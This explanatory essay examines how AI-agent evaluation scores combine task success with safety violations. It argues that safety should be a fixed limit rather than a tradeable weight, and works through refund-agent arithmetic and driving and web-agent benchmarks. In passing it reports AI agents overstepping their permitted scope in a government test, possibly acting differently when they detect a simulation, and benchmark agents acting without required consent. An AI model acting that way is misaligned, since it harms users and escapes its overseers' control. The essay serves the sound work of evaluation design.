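# Fixed Safety Constraints in Agent Evaluation Scores, and How They Let Many People Decide Trade-offs

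## Composite scores, weights and constraints

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling software tools or changing records in a database. Developers test an agent repeatedly, measuring how often it completes the task, what each run costs, how long the user waits, and whether it did anything the rules forbid. Many teams then combine these measures into a single score so that they can rank candidates. How a team includes safety in that score affects both the ranking and who in the organisation can make a decision without asking for approval.

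Suppose a team of a dozen people changes the same agent every week. One person rewrites the instructions, and the agent completes more tasks but runs slower. Another swaps in a cheaper model, which lowers costs but gives a few more customers a wrong answer. Nearly every change improves one measure and worsens another, and the team has no written rule for how much of one to trade for the other. The team's leader therefore looks at the numbers and decides each case by feel. Even if the leader decides well, the team has to wait for each decision and cannot predict the next one from the last.

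Teams seem to rely heavily on this sort of judgement in practice. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. Fifteen had no benchmark set (a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied instead on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the 31 practitioners who described their evaluation methods relied on people to check the output. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 AI product companies, of which 17 had low confidence that model updates improved their product, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and 7 had no explicit evaluation criteria. A company without explicit criteria can only settle a trade-off by somebody's judgement. Both samples are small, and the figures describe how teams test rather than who makes the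 final decision.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes teams that get surprisingly far on manual testing and intuition. But once the agent is in wide use and users report that it feels worse after a change, the team is "flying blind".

### What an agent evaluation measures

An evaluation gives an agent a task and grades the result. Agents often behave differently on the same task, so evaluators run each task several times, and each attempt is called a run. A grader can check the final state, such as whether the database contains a refund regardless of what the agent told the customer, or the record of steps the agent took. Anthropic sketches an evaluation of a support agent that checks both. The ticket must be resolved and the refund processed. The agent must also have verified the customer's identity, kept the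 refund to 100 or less and finished within ten turns, while a language model judges whether it showed empathy. The evaluation also tracks token use and response time.

Each candidate under test is a *version*, which consists of a model together with its prompt and tools. The evaluation covers the whole configuration because the rest of it can change the result as much as the model does. Lu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 inside two commercial agent products, and it scored 64.41 out of 100 in one and 53.45 in the other.

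A *violation* is an action the safety rules forbid, whether or not the task succeeds. For example, the rules in *Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent benchmark, forbid emailing a recipient the task never authorised, closing a ticket whose problem is unresolved, and deleting a calendar event the request did not cover. An agent could do some of these things and still complete its task, so a success rate cannot replace a safety measure.

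The *violation rate* is the share of runs that contain at least one violation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead report compliance, the fraction of tasks without a violation. They tested 15 models, in part on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. The most common violation there was a wrong charge or refund. A violation rate doesn't measure severity, so an unnecessary disclosure of one order number counts the same as a leak of a thousand addresses. Rabanser and colleagues keep a separate severity score for that reason. They also used a language model to detect violations, so any errors it makes affect the rate.

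### One number from several measures

A *composite score* is one number computed from several measures of a version. In its commonest form each measure has a *weight*, a multiplier, and the score is the sum of the products. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents in companies, has a typical one:

score = w₁ × cost + w₂ × latency + w₃ × efficacy + w₄ × assurance + w₅ × reliability

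Latency is the waiting time, efficacy is task success, and assurance is the term nearest to safety. Cost and latency are rescaled so that all five terms are comparable. The weights sum to 1 and default to 0.2 each, but users can change them. The framework's suggested weights are 0.4 for reliability and 0.3 for assurance in financial services, and 0.35 for latency for customer-facing agents.

The framework's own results show why people want a composite score. One agent completed 74.1% of tasks at a cost of $5.12, while another completed 68.7% at $0.31 with a third of the latency. Neither is better on every measure, so to rank them someone must decide how much extra cost and latency the higher completion rate justifies. Some evidence suggests that a composite captures what practitioners care about. *AgentStripes* (2026), which proposes a maturity model for AI agents, reports that the composite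 score from *Beyond Accuracy* had a correlation of 0.83 with readiness ratings from 15 enterprise deployment leads, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. But 15 raters is a small sample, and agreement with experienced people does not show that an agent will produce better results after release.

Composite scores are older than AI agents. Web companies have long used A/B tests, which compare two variants of a page by showing each to a random share of users, and they had the same problem of metrics moving in opposite directions. They addressed it with an *overall evaluation criterion*. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, defines this as a quantitative measure of an experiment's objective that experimenters can obtain within the length of the test and believe drives the organisation's long-term goals. The book recommends a single metric, which can be a weighted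 combination of several if necessary.

In 2012 an employee at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, proposed lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below. The idea had low priority in the backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Revenue alone would be a poor criterion, because a site can raise it by covering the page with ads and driving users away. Bing therefore weighs revenue against measures of user experience, such as sessions per user, and those measures did not significantly worsen in this test.

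The six months in the backlog are the part relevant to the team of a dozen. Kohavi and colleagues hold that organisations are poor at guessing the value of ideas, and they put personal opinion on the lowest rung of their ladder of evidence, labelled HiPPO, short for the highest-paid person's opinion. When people have agreed on a criterion beforehand, a test result can replace that opinion in deciding on an ordinary change.

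Agreeing on a single evaluation criterion is hard. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe practice at the music service Spotify. They write that a criterion takes prolonged research and strong alignment, that a large company may be too diverse for a single one, and that experimenters may not understand their results if the formula is complicated. But without an explicit rule, the heuristics behind a release decision are seldom transparent and often differ from team to team. They add that a criterion usually defines success by trading outcomes against one another, and commonly leaves out those that should not get worse. Spotify handles some of these with *guardrail metrics*, which may not fall by more than a set margin. In one of their examples, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play,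 and podcast minutes are the guardrail.

### A price or a requirement

The ratio of two weights sets an *exchange rate*, which is how much of one measure makes up for a loss of another. Suppose a score adds one point for each percentage point of task success and subtracts ten points for each dollar a run costs. A change that adds 20 cents to the cost of every run is then worth making only if it raises success by more than two percentage points. Anyone with the formula can work this out. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of safety in robot-control models, describes a scheme that scores navigation agents in money. The score is the revenue from the task minus weighted costs for collision damage, spilled cargo, delay and the like.

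Even when the weights are public, the exchange rate between success and cost can be hard to see. *Beyond Accuracy* rescales cost so that the cheapest and most expensive candidates mark the ends of the scale. If the candidates cost between $0.50 and $5.50, equal weights make one percentage point of success worth 5 cents. Adding a candidate at $10.50 raises that to 10 cents without changing the weights. A team that wants its members to calculate trade-offs for themselves has to publish the exchange rates in units they use, such as cents per percentage point.

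Changing the weights sometimes has little effect on a ranking. When the weights in *Claw-Eval* were varied, the ranking by average score stayed largely the same. Its agreement with the original order was always 0.93 or above, where 1 means an identical order. The versions a team argues over are those with similar scores or opposite strengths, and weights should matter most in choosing between them.

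A *fixed constraint* is a requirement that every version must meet, however good its other results are. The number in it is the *limit*, such as a violation rate of at most 0.5%. A *tradeable term* is a measure, such as cost or speed, that the team may give up for gains elsewhere. Someone has to decide whether a measure is tradeable, and the answer depends on how the agent is used. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran their agents on hourly or overnight batches of requests, where a slower run matters little. Others ran voice agents that had to keep pace with human conversation, for which a maximum delay is close to a fixed constraint.

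The designers of agent evaluations disagree about how to account for safety. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark, includes it in a weighted sum and gives the safety of the outcome the dominant weight. Even so, a high enough score for success may offset unsafe behavior. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a hard constraint, arguing that an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. *ClawTrack* (2026) keeps safety inside the score as a *gate*, a pass-or-fail check that reduces the task score to zero if the agent takes one unsafe action.

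Constraints also have drawbacks. A limit of 0.5% accepts a version at 0.49% and rejects one at 0.51%, though the two are practically the same, and it gives no credit for getting from 0.4% down to 0.1%. It may also reduce task success. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* reports that greater safety awareness often comes with fewer completed tasks. This doesn't always hold, since Rabanser and colleagues found that each provider's most capable model also had the highest compliance, so a new model may improve both safety and task success. The conflict is probably sharpest for a team that has one model and is adjusting everything around it.

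### An invented example: the refund agent

The following case and its figures are invented. A retailer has an agent that handles refund requests. A violation is either a payment the refund policy forbids or a leak of customer data. The team can choose from versions A, B and C, and version D arrives later.

| Version | Task success | Violation rate | Runs with a violation, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
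| A | 70% | 0.1% | 10 |
| B | 78% | 0.4% | 40 |
| C | 86% | 2.0% | 200 |
| D (later) | 95% | 2.5% | 250 |

The limit is a violation rate of 0.5%. The versions also differ in cost and speed, which can be traded off. The table lists the true rates, as if the retailer knew them exactly. A real team would have to estimate them from a finite number of runs.

In 10,000 requests, C completes 800 more tasks than B, but 160 more of its runs contain a forbidden payment or a leak. The manager who watches the customer queue may well prefer C, while the colleague who answers for data leaks will prefer B. They agree on the counts but weigh a violation differently. Until that weight is fixed, their leader has to settle the dispute, and settle it again when D is added with its 95%. With the limit in force, C and D are both excluded, and the two colleagues can compare A and B on cost and speed.

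The more general claim to examine is that if an organisation makes safety a fixed constraint and publishes the exchange rates among its other measures, the people who work on each part of the agent can decide most trade-offs themselves. For example, whoever edits the refund agent's instructions could accept slower replies in return for more completed tasks at the published rate, without asking anyone, as long as the new version stays within the safety limit. The Spotify framework allows a similar division of labour. Schultzberg and colleagues describe how the company can require every experiment to show that it does not harm certain important metrics, while leaving each team free to choose the metrics it wants to improve.

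That claim says "most" because somebody still has to choose 0.5% rather than 0.1% or 1%, and to decide what counts as a violation. The claim also depends on three conditions that the invented example assumes. The team must be able to tell a version at 0.4% from one at 0.6%, the exchange rates must be roughly right, and the list of forbidden actions must cover the harms that matter. A team could keep every version under its limit and still do damage through an action that nobody thought to forbid.

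## Why a weighted safety term can be traded away

The retailer in the refund example could try to manage without a limit. It could put the violation rate into the score beside task success, with a weight that reflects how much the company cares about forbidden payments and leaks. The simplest score of this kind is

score = (1 − w) × success + w × (1 − violation rate)

Both measures are fractions between 0 and 1, and w is the weight on safety. The formula leaves out cost and speed to keep the arithmetic short.

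Suppose a change to the agent raises both the success rate and the violation rate. The first rise adds (1 − w) times its size to the score, and the second subtracts w times its size. They cancel when

rise in success = w / (1 − w) × rise in violation rate

So w / (1 − w) is the exchange rate, the number of percentage points of success that offset a one-point rise in the violation rate. Because both rates are shares of the same runs, it is also the number of extra completed tasks that offset one extra run with a violation. At w = 0.3 the exchange rate is 3/7, or about 0.43, so three more completed refunds offset seven more runs with a forbidden payment or a leak. Someone who chose 0.3 because it sounded like a generous share for safety would probably not have agreed to that trade if it had been stated explicitly.

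At this weight C scores highest, with 0.896 against 0.845 for B and 0.790 for A. In 10,000 requests, C has 160 more runs with a violation than B, which 69 or so extra completed tasks would offset, and it completes 800 more. B scores highest only at weights between 0.833 and 0.964. Above 0.833, one violation counts for more than 800/160 = 5 completed tasks, so B overtakes C. Above 0.964, one violation counts for more than 800/30, or about 27, completed tasks, so A overtakes B, which completes 800 more tasks than A but has 30 more runs with a violation.

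| Weight w | Completed tasks per violation | A | B | C | D (later) | Best of A to C | Best once D arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.7897 | 0.8448 | 0.8960 | 0.9575 | C | D |
| 0.85 | 5.67 | 0.9542 | 0.9636 | 0.9620 | 0.9713 | B | D |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.9691 | 0.9744 | 0.9680 | 0.9725 | B | B |
| 0.97 | 32.33 | 0.9900 | 0.9895 | 0.9764 | 0.9743 | A | A |

The safety weight is hard to debate because equal increases in it do not equally increase the number of unfinished tasks that count as much as one violation. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 raises that number from 0.43 to 1, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 raises it from 9 to 99. A team debating whether safety deserves 85% or 90% of the score is debating whether a data leak is as bad as six unfinished refunds or nine.

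### The same trade in published scores

*Beyond Accuracy* weights its terms equally by default, so one point of assurance trades for one point of success. The cheapest candidate also gets as many points for its cost as an agent with perfect assurance gets for its safety. The framework suggests a higher assurance weight for financial services, which means that a larger gain elsewhere is needed to make up for lost assurance, but the trade is still possible.

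A medical example shows how a good average can hide a serious omission. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents an illustrative system in which one language-model agent writes a risk assessment for a patient about to have surgery, specialist agents write their own, and another model scores how well they agree. One such risk is past treatment with bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs sensitive for years. The high oxygen levels routinely used under anaesthesia may then cause severe and sometimes fatal damage. The score gives 30% to coverage of the specialists' risks, 30% to critical items, 20% to correctness, and 10% each to the order of the risks and the proposed actions. If the assessment omits one major critical item, the critical-items component can be at most 0.40.

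An assessment with such an omission but full marks everywhere else would get 0.3 × 40 + 70 = 82 out of 100, or slightly less, since the missing item should also reduce coverage. The scheme grades anything from 70 to 89 as medium agreement. Its designers evidently saw the problem, because they added a rule outside the weighted sum that caps the whole score at 69 and sends the case to a person when a major item is missed. Clegg and colleagues warn more generally that the weight of one metric can reduce that of another that bears directly on patient harm. They reported no error rates, so the example doesn't show how often assessments with major omissions would score this high.

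### When a more capable version arrives

Suppose the retailer understands this and wants B. It tests a few weights on A, B and C, and adopts 0.85 because that weight puts B first, with 0.9636 against 0.9620 for C. Then it tests D, which scores 0.971. The retailer chose the weight to keep out a version with a 2% violation rate, but D now ranks first with a rate of 2.5%.

The formula is working correctly. A weight of 0.85 means that 5.67 completed tasks make up for one violation, and D completes 1,700 more tasks than B with 210 more violations, or about eight more tasks for each additional violation. If the company meant to set that exchange rate, it should choose D. But it chose 0.85 because that weight gave the right answer on three versions. Those versions could only show that the rate was somewhere between 5 and 27 tasks per violation, and D's rate falls within that range.

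A higher success rate doesn't necessarily come with more violations, and the evidence on the newest models is mixed. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took serious actions outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The tests ran only in simulation, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation.

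OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports the opposite for its broader set of evaluations. Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but both findings can be true because they come from different tasks and conditions. This matters to a team choosing a weight because a new model may be better on the team's old tasks and much worse on one kind of violation, and the gain in success can then offset the violations in the score.

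The retailer could respond to D by raising the weight to 0.9, which puts B back in front. But someone with authority has to retune the weight each time, so decisions again have to wait for the leader, and that person knows which version each weight will favour. Retuning may also stop working. If a further version, E, had 98% task success and a violation rate of 1.1%, B would beat E only if a violation counted for more than 28.6 completed tasks, and would beat A only if it counted for fewer than 26.7. No weight meets both conditions, so B could not come first, even though it has the highest success rate among the versions under the 0.5% limit.

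On a graph with violation rate on the horizontal axis and task success on the vertical axis, each version is a dot. Points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weight sets its slope. A version can come first only if one of these lines passes through its dot with no other dot above the line. At B's violation rate, the line from A to E is at 78.4% success. B has only 78%, so either A or E scores higher than B whatever the weight.

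The same thing happens in training neural networks, where developers often add a requirement to the training objective with a fixed coefficient. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example. The task is to make cos x as small as possible for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a set level between 0 and 1. The solution is the x at which sin x equals that level. If we instead drop the requirement and minimise cos x + c × sin x, the answer is π/2 for every c below 1, which ignores the requirement, and 0 for every c above 1, which meets it with far more room than necessary and gives the worst possible value of cos x. No coefficient produces the solution. They also prove that some coefficient does recover the solution if the problem is convex, which roughly means that the trade-off curve has no dents. But developers would have to know that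 coefficient, and deep learning problems are seldom convex. There is also no reason to expect a short list of agent versions to form a trade-off curve without dents.

### How large a weight would have to be

A weight can become so large that no gain in success pays for a violation. Two quantities determine how large. One is the smallest difference in violation rate that the evaluation can register, and the other is the largest possible difference in success. If the evaluation has 1,000 runs, two versions with different violation rates differ by at least 1 in 1,000. Success can range from 0 to 1. For the smallest difference in safety to outweigh the largest difference in success,

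w × 0.001 > (1 − w) × 1

which holds when w is greater than 1,000/1,001, just over 0.999. With n runs the condition is w > n/(n + 1).

Software developers use this arithmetic deliberately. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that searches for better programs by generating candidates and scoring them. If the programs play a game, the number of matches won is a coarse measure. Many candidates tie, and the search cannot tell a near miss from a poor attempt. Google Cloud's documentation for the system recommends adding a finer measure as a tie-breaker:

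score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible), with w < 1

Here w is the weight on the secondary measure. Matches come in whole numbers and the fraction of points never exceeds 1, so with a weight below 1, points can never make up for a lost match. The documentation warns that a badly chosen weight will lead the system to give up wins for points.

For the refund agent, runs without a violation take the place of matches won, and the success rate takes the place of points. With 1,000 runs and a tie-breaker weight below 1, the safety count has more than 1,000/1,001 of the total weight, which is the condition derived above. Task success becomes the tie-breaker, so it affects the ranking only between versions with exactly the same number of violations. In 1,000 runs that matched their true rates, A would have one violation, B four, C twenty and D twenty-five, so there would be no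 ties and A would win whatever success rates the others had.

This is stricter than a limit. If A had three violations and B four, the score would rank A higher despite B's eight extra points of success. Both would pass a limit of 0.5%, and the team could then choose between them on their other merits. The score would even rank an agent that refused every request above all four, because it would have no violations.

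The condition also depends on the number of runs. Suppose the retailer sets w at 0.9993, which is enough for 1,000 runs, and later extends the evaluation to 10,000 runs to get better estimates. The smallest possible difference in safety is now 1 in 10,000, so an improvement of about 14 percentage points in success can offset it, even though the formula hasn't changed. To make safety non-negotiable again, the team would have to raise w above 0.9999.

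For the refund agent, no weight is large enough to exclude every version over the 0.5% limit yet small enough to keep single violations from deciding the result. The weight would have to exceed about 0.9955 to stop a version that was barely over the limit and completed every task from beating B, but A already overtakes B at 0.964.

### Rescaling the measures

The scores so far use success and violation rates without rescaling, but teams often rescale measures before combining them. Google Cloud advises this for AlphaEvolve because a measure with no upper bound would otherwise dominate one that runs from 0 to 1. Teams may be tempted to rescale violation rates because they vary so little. In the refund example, the safety term runs only from 0.980 for C to 0.999 for A, while success runs from 0.70 to 0.86, so at a weight of 0.3 the safety term barely changes the score.

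One remedy is to rescale the safety term so that the safest version tested gets 1 and the least safe gets 0. With the weight still at 0.3, this changes the winner from C to B, which scores 0.799 against 0.790 for A and 0.602 for C. Dividing by the range of 0.019 also multiplies the exchange rate by about 53, from 0.43 completed tasks per violation to 22.6. The team may be pleased with the result, but it has changed the exchange rate without discussing what it should be.

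As with cost in *Beyond Accuracy*, the new exchange rate also depends on which versions are compared. Suppose a colleague adds a reckless version that completes half its tasks and has a violation rate of 10%. Nobody would release it, and it finishes last. But it widens the range of violation rates from 0.019 to 0.099, which lowers the exchange rate to 4.3. Violations now count for less against completed tasks, and C beats B by 0.844 to 0.837. This can happen by accident, but someone who wants C released could also add such a version on purpose.

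Google Cloud's documentation suggests dividing each measure by its starting value, so that every measure begins at 1.0. The score then no longer depends on the other candidates, but it does depend on the starting version. Let the score be (1 − w) times relative success minus w times the relative violation rate, with w = 0.1. If the retailer starts from B, one violation cancels out 21.7 completed tasks and B wins. With the same weight, a violation cancels out 4.8 tasks if the retailer starts from C, and C wins. If it starts from A, a violation cancels out 78 tasks and A wins. Each additional violation lowers the score more when the starting violation rate is lower, so a team that began with an unsafe agent gets a more lenient score than one that began with a safe agent. A team whose first version had no violations cannot use the method, because it would have to divide by zero.

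Fixed end points avoid both difficulties. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) converts marks on a scale from 1 to 10 into fractions by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, so a given mark is worth the same whichever platforms are compared. This keeps the exchange rate constant, but safety can still be traded away at that rate. The framework has a separate rule that no capability score should make up for a failed authorisation control.

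### A trade-off without a stated level

Ramirez and colleagues trace these difficulties to a single cause, which is that a coefficient sets a trade-off between two quantities and controls the level of each only indirectly. They repeated an earlier experiment in which the goal was to remove at least half of a neural network's parameters. They could not work out the right coefficient from that target, so they needed seven complete training runs to find it, two to bracket the value and five to narrow it down. A coefficient found this way rarely works for another model or task.

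The search takes less effort when ranking finished versions, since recalculating a score takes no time. But the lack of a stated violation limit matters just as much there. Anyone with the test results can check whether a version's violation rate is at most 0.5%, whereas a weight of 0.85 gives them no limit to check against. If a manager raises the limit from 0.5% to 1%, colleagues can see that the company now accepts twice as many violations. Lowering the weight from 0.90 to 0.85 may have a larger effect, yet it looks like a routine adjustment. In the refund example, it replaces B with D and multiplies violations by six. Ramirez and colleagues make the same point about a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. Under a fixed penalty, the model may produce a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though no one wrote down that this trade was acceptable.

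They criticize penalties and weighted sums only for non-negotiable requirements, and consider them reasonable for a quantity that is a preference or one aim among several. By that standard, the refund agent's cost and speed belong in a weighted score. So does a minor violation, such as a reply that breaks the style rules, if the retailer can honestly say how many completed refunds it is worth. To include leaks of customer data, the retailer would have to be willing to publish such a number and accept every trade it implied, including trades offered by versions of the agent that no one has built yet. Designers who are not willing to do that take safety out of the average, as *Claw-Eval* does by multiplying the rest of the score by the safety term instead of adding it.

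## Ways to make the safety term non-negotiable

Multiplying a score by a safety term, instead of adding the term, does not always prevent trading safety for other gains. It depends on which values the term can take and whether the team applies it to a whole version or to single runs. The same conditions determine whether other rules that look like safety gates work that way. Several of these rules still allow a trade that their users probably meant to forbid.

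The refund agent is a convenient test of whether a rule enforces the safety limit. Versions A and B meet the retailer's limit of 0.5%, while C and D complete more tasks but exceed it, so the rule should never rank C or D first.

### Discard, then rank

The most direct rule is a gate followed by a ranking. The team discards every version over the limit and ranks the rest on the tradeable terms. If task success is the only such term,

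score = success, for versions with a violation rate of at most 0.5%

C and D drop out, and B beats A by 78% to 70%. A version like E, with 98% success and a 1.1% violation rate, drops out too, which leaves B first. No weight could put B ahead of both A and E. Each version passes or fails on its own results, so nobody can reverse the order of two versions by submitting another one, as they could when the score rescaled violation rates by the range among the candidates.

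Violations below the limit don't affect the ranking, so a version with 78.1% success and a violation rate of 0.49% would beat B, even though in 10,000 runs it completes only ten more tasks and has nine more violations. A team that objects to this can also keep the violation rate in the ranking, with a published weight such as five completed tasks per violation. The other version would then need 45 more completed tasks to offset its nine more violations, so B would stay ahead. Without the limit, a single weight had to exclude C and D and also rank A against B, which is why it needed retuning. With the limit, the weight only has to rank A against B, and a roughly correct value is enough.

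The gate can also reject every version, leaving none to rank. At a limit of 0.05%, all four versions fail, and the retailer must either release none of them or change the limit. The team also needs a large number of runs to learn which side of the limit a version is on, and it can't apply the rule without knowing that.

Evaluation tools offer gates as a setting. The AgentEvals documentation page *Verdicts* describes the usual procedure, in which each grader gives a test a score between 0 and 1 and the tool takes a weighted average. An average of 0.8 or more is a pass, 0.6 to 0.8 is borderline, and anything lower is a fail. The page suggests weights of 5 for safety, 3 for correctness and 1 for style. With those weights alone, an answer with full marks for correctness and style passes with a safety score of 0.65. To prevent this, the user can mark a criterion "required: true", so that missing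 it fails the test whatever the average. Another setting, "safety_gate", fails the test if a chosen safety check fails and otherwise averages the remaining scores.

The "required" setting takes effect only when the criterion scores exactly 0.0. In the page's example, safety is a required criterion with a weight of 1 and accuracy has a weight of 2. If the safety grader gives partial marks, an answer that scores 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for accuracy averages 0.83 and passes. Anyone who uses this setting to enforce a fixed constraint therefore needs a grader that gives only 0 or 1.

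*Composite Graders*, from the documentation of a similar tool called AgentV, gives an example that weights safety at 0.3 and quality at 0.7, so an unsafe answer of perfect quality scores 0.7. Alternatively, a short script can return 0.0 whenever the safety grader fails. The script has to be the last step in the calculation, because AgentV by default averages all the graders listed for a test. If the script returns 0 and a separate grader with equal weight returns 1, the test scores 0.5. AgentV also lets a language model settle conflicts between the graders' results, which replaces the leader's case-by-case judgement with a model's.

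Both tools apply their gates to one test at a time. If the retailer ran version C through 1,000 tests, about 20 would fail on safety, and the summary would list them among the other failures. To apply its 0.5% limit, the retailer would have to count those 20 separately and compare them with the five allowed. Otherwise, a safety violation counts as just one failed test, and the version can make up for it by passing another.

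### Multiplying by a safety factor

A gate can also take the form of a multiplication:

score = success × g, where g is 1 if the violation rate is at most 0.5% and 0 otherwise

A scores 0.70, B scores 0.78, and C and D score 0. This is the same rule as before, except that rejected versions stay on the list, tied at zero.

It stops being a gate if the team multiplies by the share of runs without a violation instead:

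score = success × (1 − violation rate)

Multiplying success by safety gives C a score of 0.86 × 0.98 = 0.843, which beats B's 0.78 × 0.996 = 0.777. A gets 0.699 and D gets 0.926, so the order is the same as on success alone. C could have a violation in 9.6% of its runs and still outscore B. Near B's results, one more violation lowers the score about as much as 0.8 of a completed task raises it. A violation would count for more in a weighted sum that gave safety and success equal weight.

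The team can penalize violations more heavily by raising the safety factor to a power. B scores higher than C once the power exceeds about 6, but D then scores higher than both until the power exceeds about 9.3. Above 36, A ranks first. The power is effectively another weight, and the team would have to retune it as new versions arrived.

AgentEvals can also take the lowest of several measures as the score, but this has even less effect when applied to whole versions. All four versions have a success rate lower than their share of runs without a violation, so each version's score is its success rate, and D ranks first.

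A well-known score of the multiplying kind comes from self-driving software. In the benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024), a program receives sensor data from a real street scene and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path among recorded traffic, which does not react to it. The score for the scene is

NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying within the drivable area. The terms in the weighted average are progress along the route (EP), comfort (C), and time to collision (TTC), which checks the safety margin to other vehicles. All five lie between 0 and 1. If the car hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, NC is 0, and if it leaves the drivable area, DAC is 0. In either case the scene scores 0, regardless of the other terms.

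Hitting a static object sets NC to 0.5, which halves the score, so a path that hits an object can still outscore one that hits nothing. A path that hits a static object but earns full marks otherwise scores 0.5, while a path that hits nothing but makes no progress and comes too close to another vehicle scores at most 2/12, or 0.17.

The larger loophole is in the last step, where *NAVSIM* averages the scores over all scenes. The safety factor stops a program from offsetting a collision with progress in the same scene, but averaging lets it do so with progress in other scenes. Suppose a program would score about 0.95 in each of 1,000 scenes but hits a pedestrian in one of them. That scene's score falls to zero, and the program can make up the loss with 0.23 percentage points more progress in every scene.

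Published results contain a small trade of this sort. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists component scores for two driving programs on the benchmark's test set:

| Program | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR-Scale | 99.1 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 100 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 94.8 |

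DriveZero is no better on any safety measure and slightly worse on two, yet it has the higher score. Its extra 1.5 points of progress add about 0.6 points to its score, while its worse results on collisions and time to collision subtract roughly 0.5. These differences are small and may not mean much for either program, but they show that the formula pushes developers to trade safety for progress.

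Human drivers score 94.8 on the same scenes, with 100 on all three safety measures and 87.5 on progress. The benchmark drops scenes in which the human scores below 0.8, partly to remove annotation errors, which slightly raises the human scores. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports 94.9 for one program and 95.5 for a larger version of it. Because the humans lost points almost entirely on progress, a program can only outscore them by making more progress, so a higher score is not evidence of safer driving.

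A team that copies this formula also has to multiply the components for each scene before averaging across scenes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that *NAVSIM* does this, and that multiplying the average components gives a different result. For DriveZero, the score would be about 93.7 instead of 94.8, presumably because a scene that scores badly on one measure often scores badly on others too.

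The benchmark's second version, which came with *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), has a longer formula. *Latent-WAM* (2026) writes it out as

NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × (EP + TTC) + 2 × (LK + HC + EC)) / 16

DDC stands for driving in the correct direction, TLC for obeying traffic lights, and LK for lane keeping. HC and EC are two measures of comfort. A multiplied factor protects only against the violations it covers. Under the 2024 formula, for example, a car could run a red light without losing points as long as it hit nothing. The new version also removes a penalty when the human driver in the recording committed the same violation (*CLOVER*, 2026). This prevents false alarms, but it also suspends a rule wherever the recorded driver broke it. Each scene's score still enters an average, so adding factors penalizes more kinds of violation without forbidding any of them for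 the program as a whole.

### No credit for a run with a violation

Benchmarks for software agents often use a similar rule for single tasks. A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task and breaks no rule on the way:

score = runs that complete the task without a violation / all runs

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) measures *completion under policy*, which counts a task as complete only if the agent breaks no policy along the way. The benchmark tests agents that operate a web browser. It has 375 tasks and 3,057 attached policies, spread across three business applications for software development, online retail and customer records. One policy requires the agent to ask before it deletes a customer record, another forbids it to invent missing data such as a bank account number, and others put parts of the application off limits. The agent receives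 the policies with every observation of the page, so it cannot break them out of ignorance.

The three agents they tested completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. In other words, about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model by now, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The comparison between the agents is more useful here:

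| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |

The stricter measure lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged. AgentWorkflowMemory still ranks first, although it acted without the required consent 37 times, compared with 4 times for WorkArena-Legacy. Its lead in completed tasks outweighed the violations.

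The refund agent gives the same result. In 10,000 runs, C completes 8,600 tasks and has 200 runs with a violation. Even if all 200 were among the completed runs, C would still have 8,400 clean successes, more than the 7,800 tasks B completes in total. D has at least 9,250 clean successes, so it beats both.

Under this rule, a violation lowers the score by at most one completed task. If every violation occurs in a run that completes its task, the ranking is the same as under a weighted sum that gives safety half the weight. A violation in a run that fails anyway doesn't lower the score, so an agent that botches a refund and leaks the customer's address gets the same zero as one that only botches the refund. A second leak in the same run doesn't lower the score either. Partly for this reason, Levy and colleagues also publish a risk ratio, which divides the number of violations of each kind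 by the number of policies of that kind and doesn't depend on whether the task succeeded.

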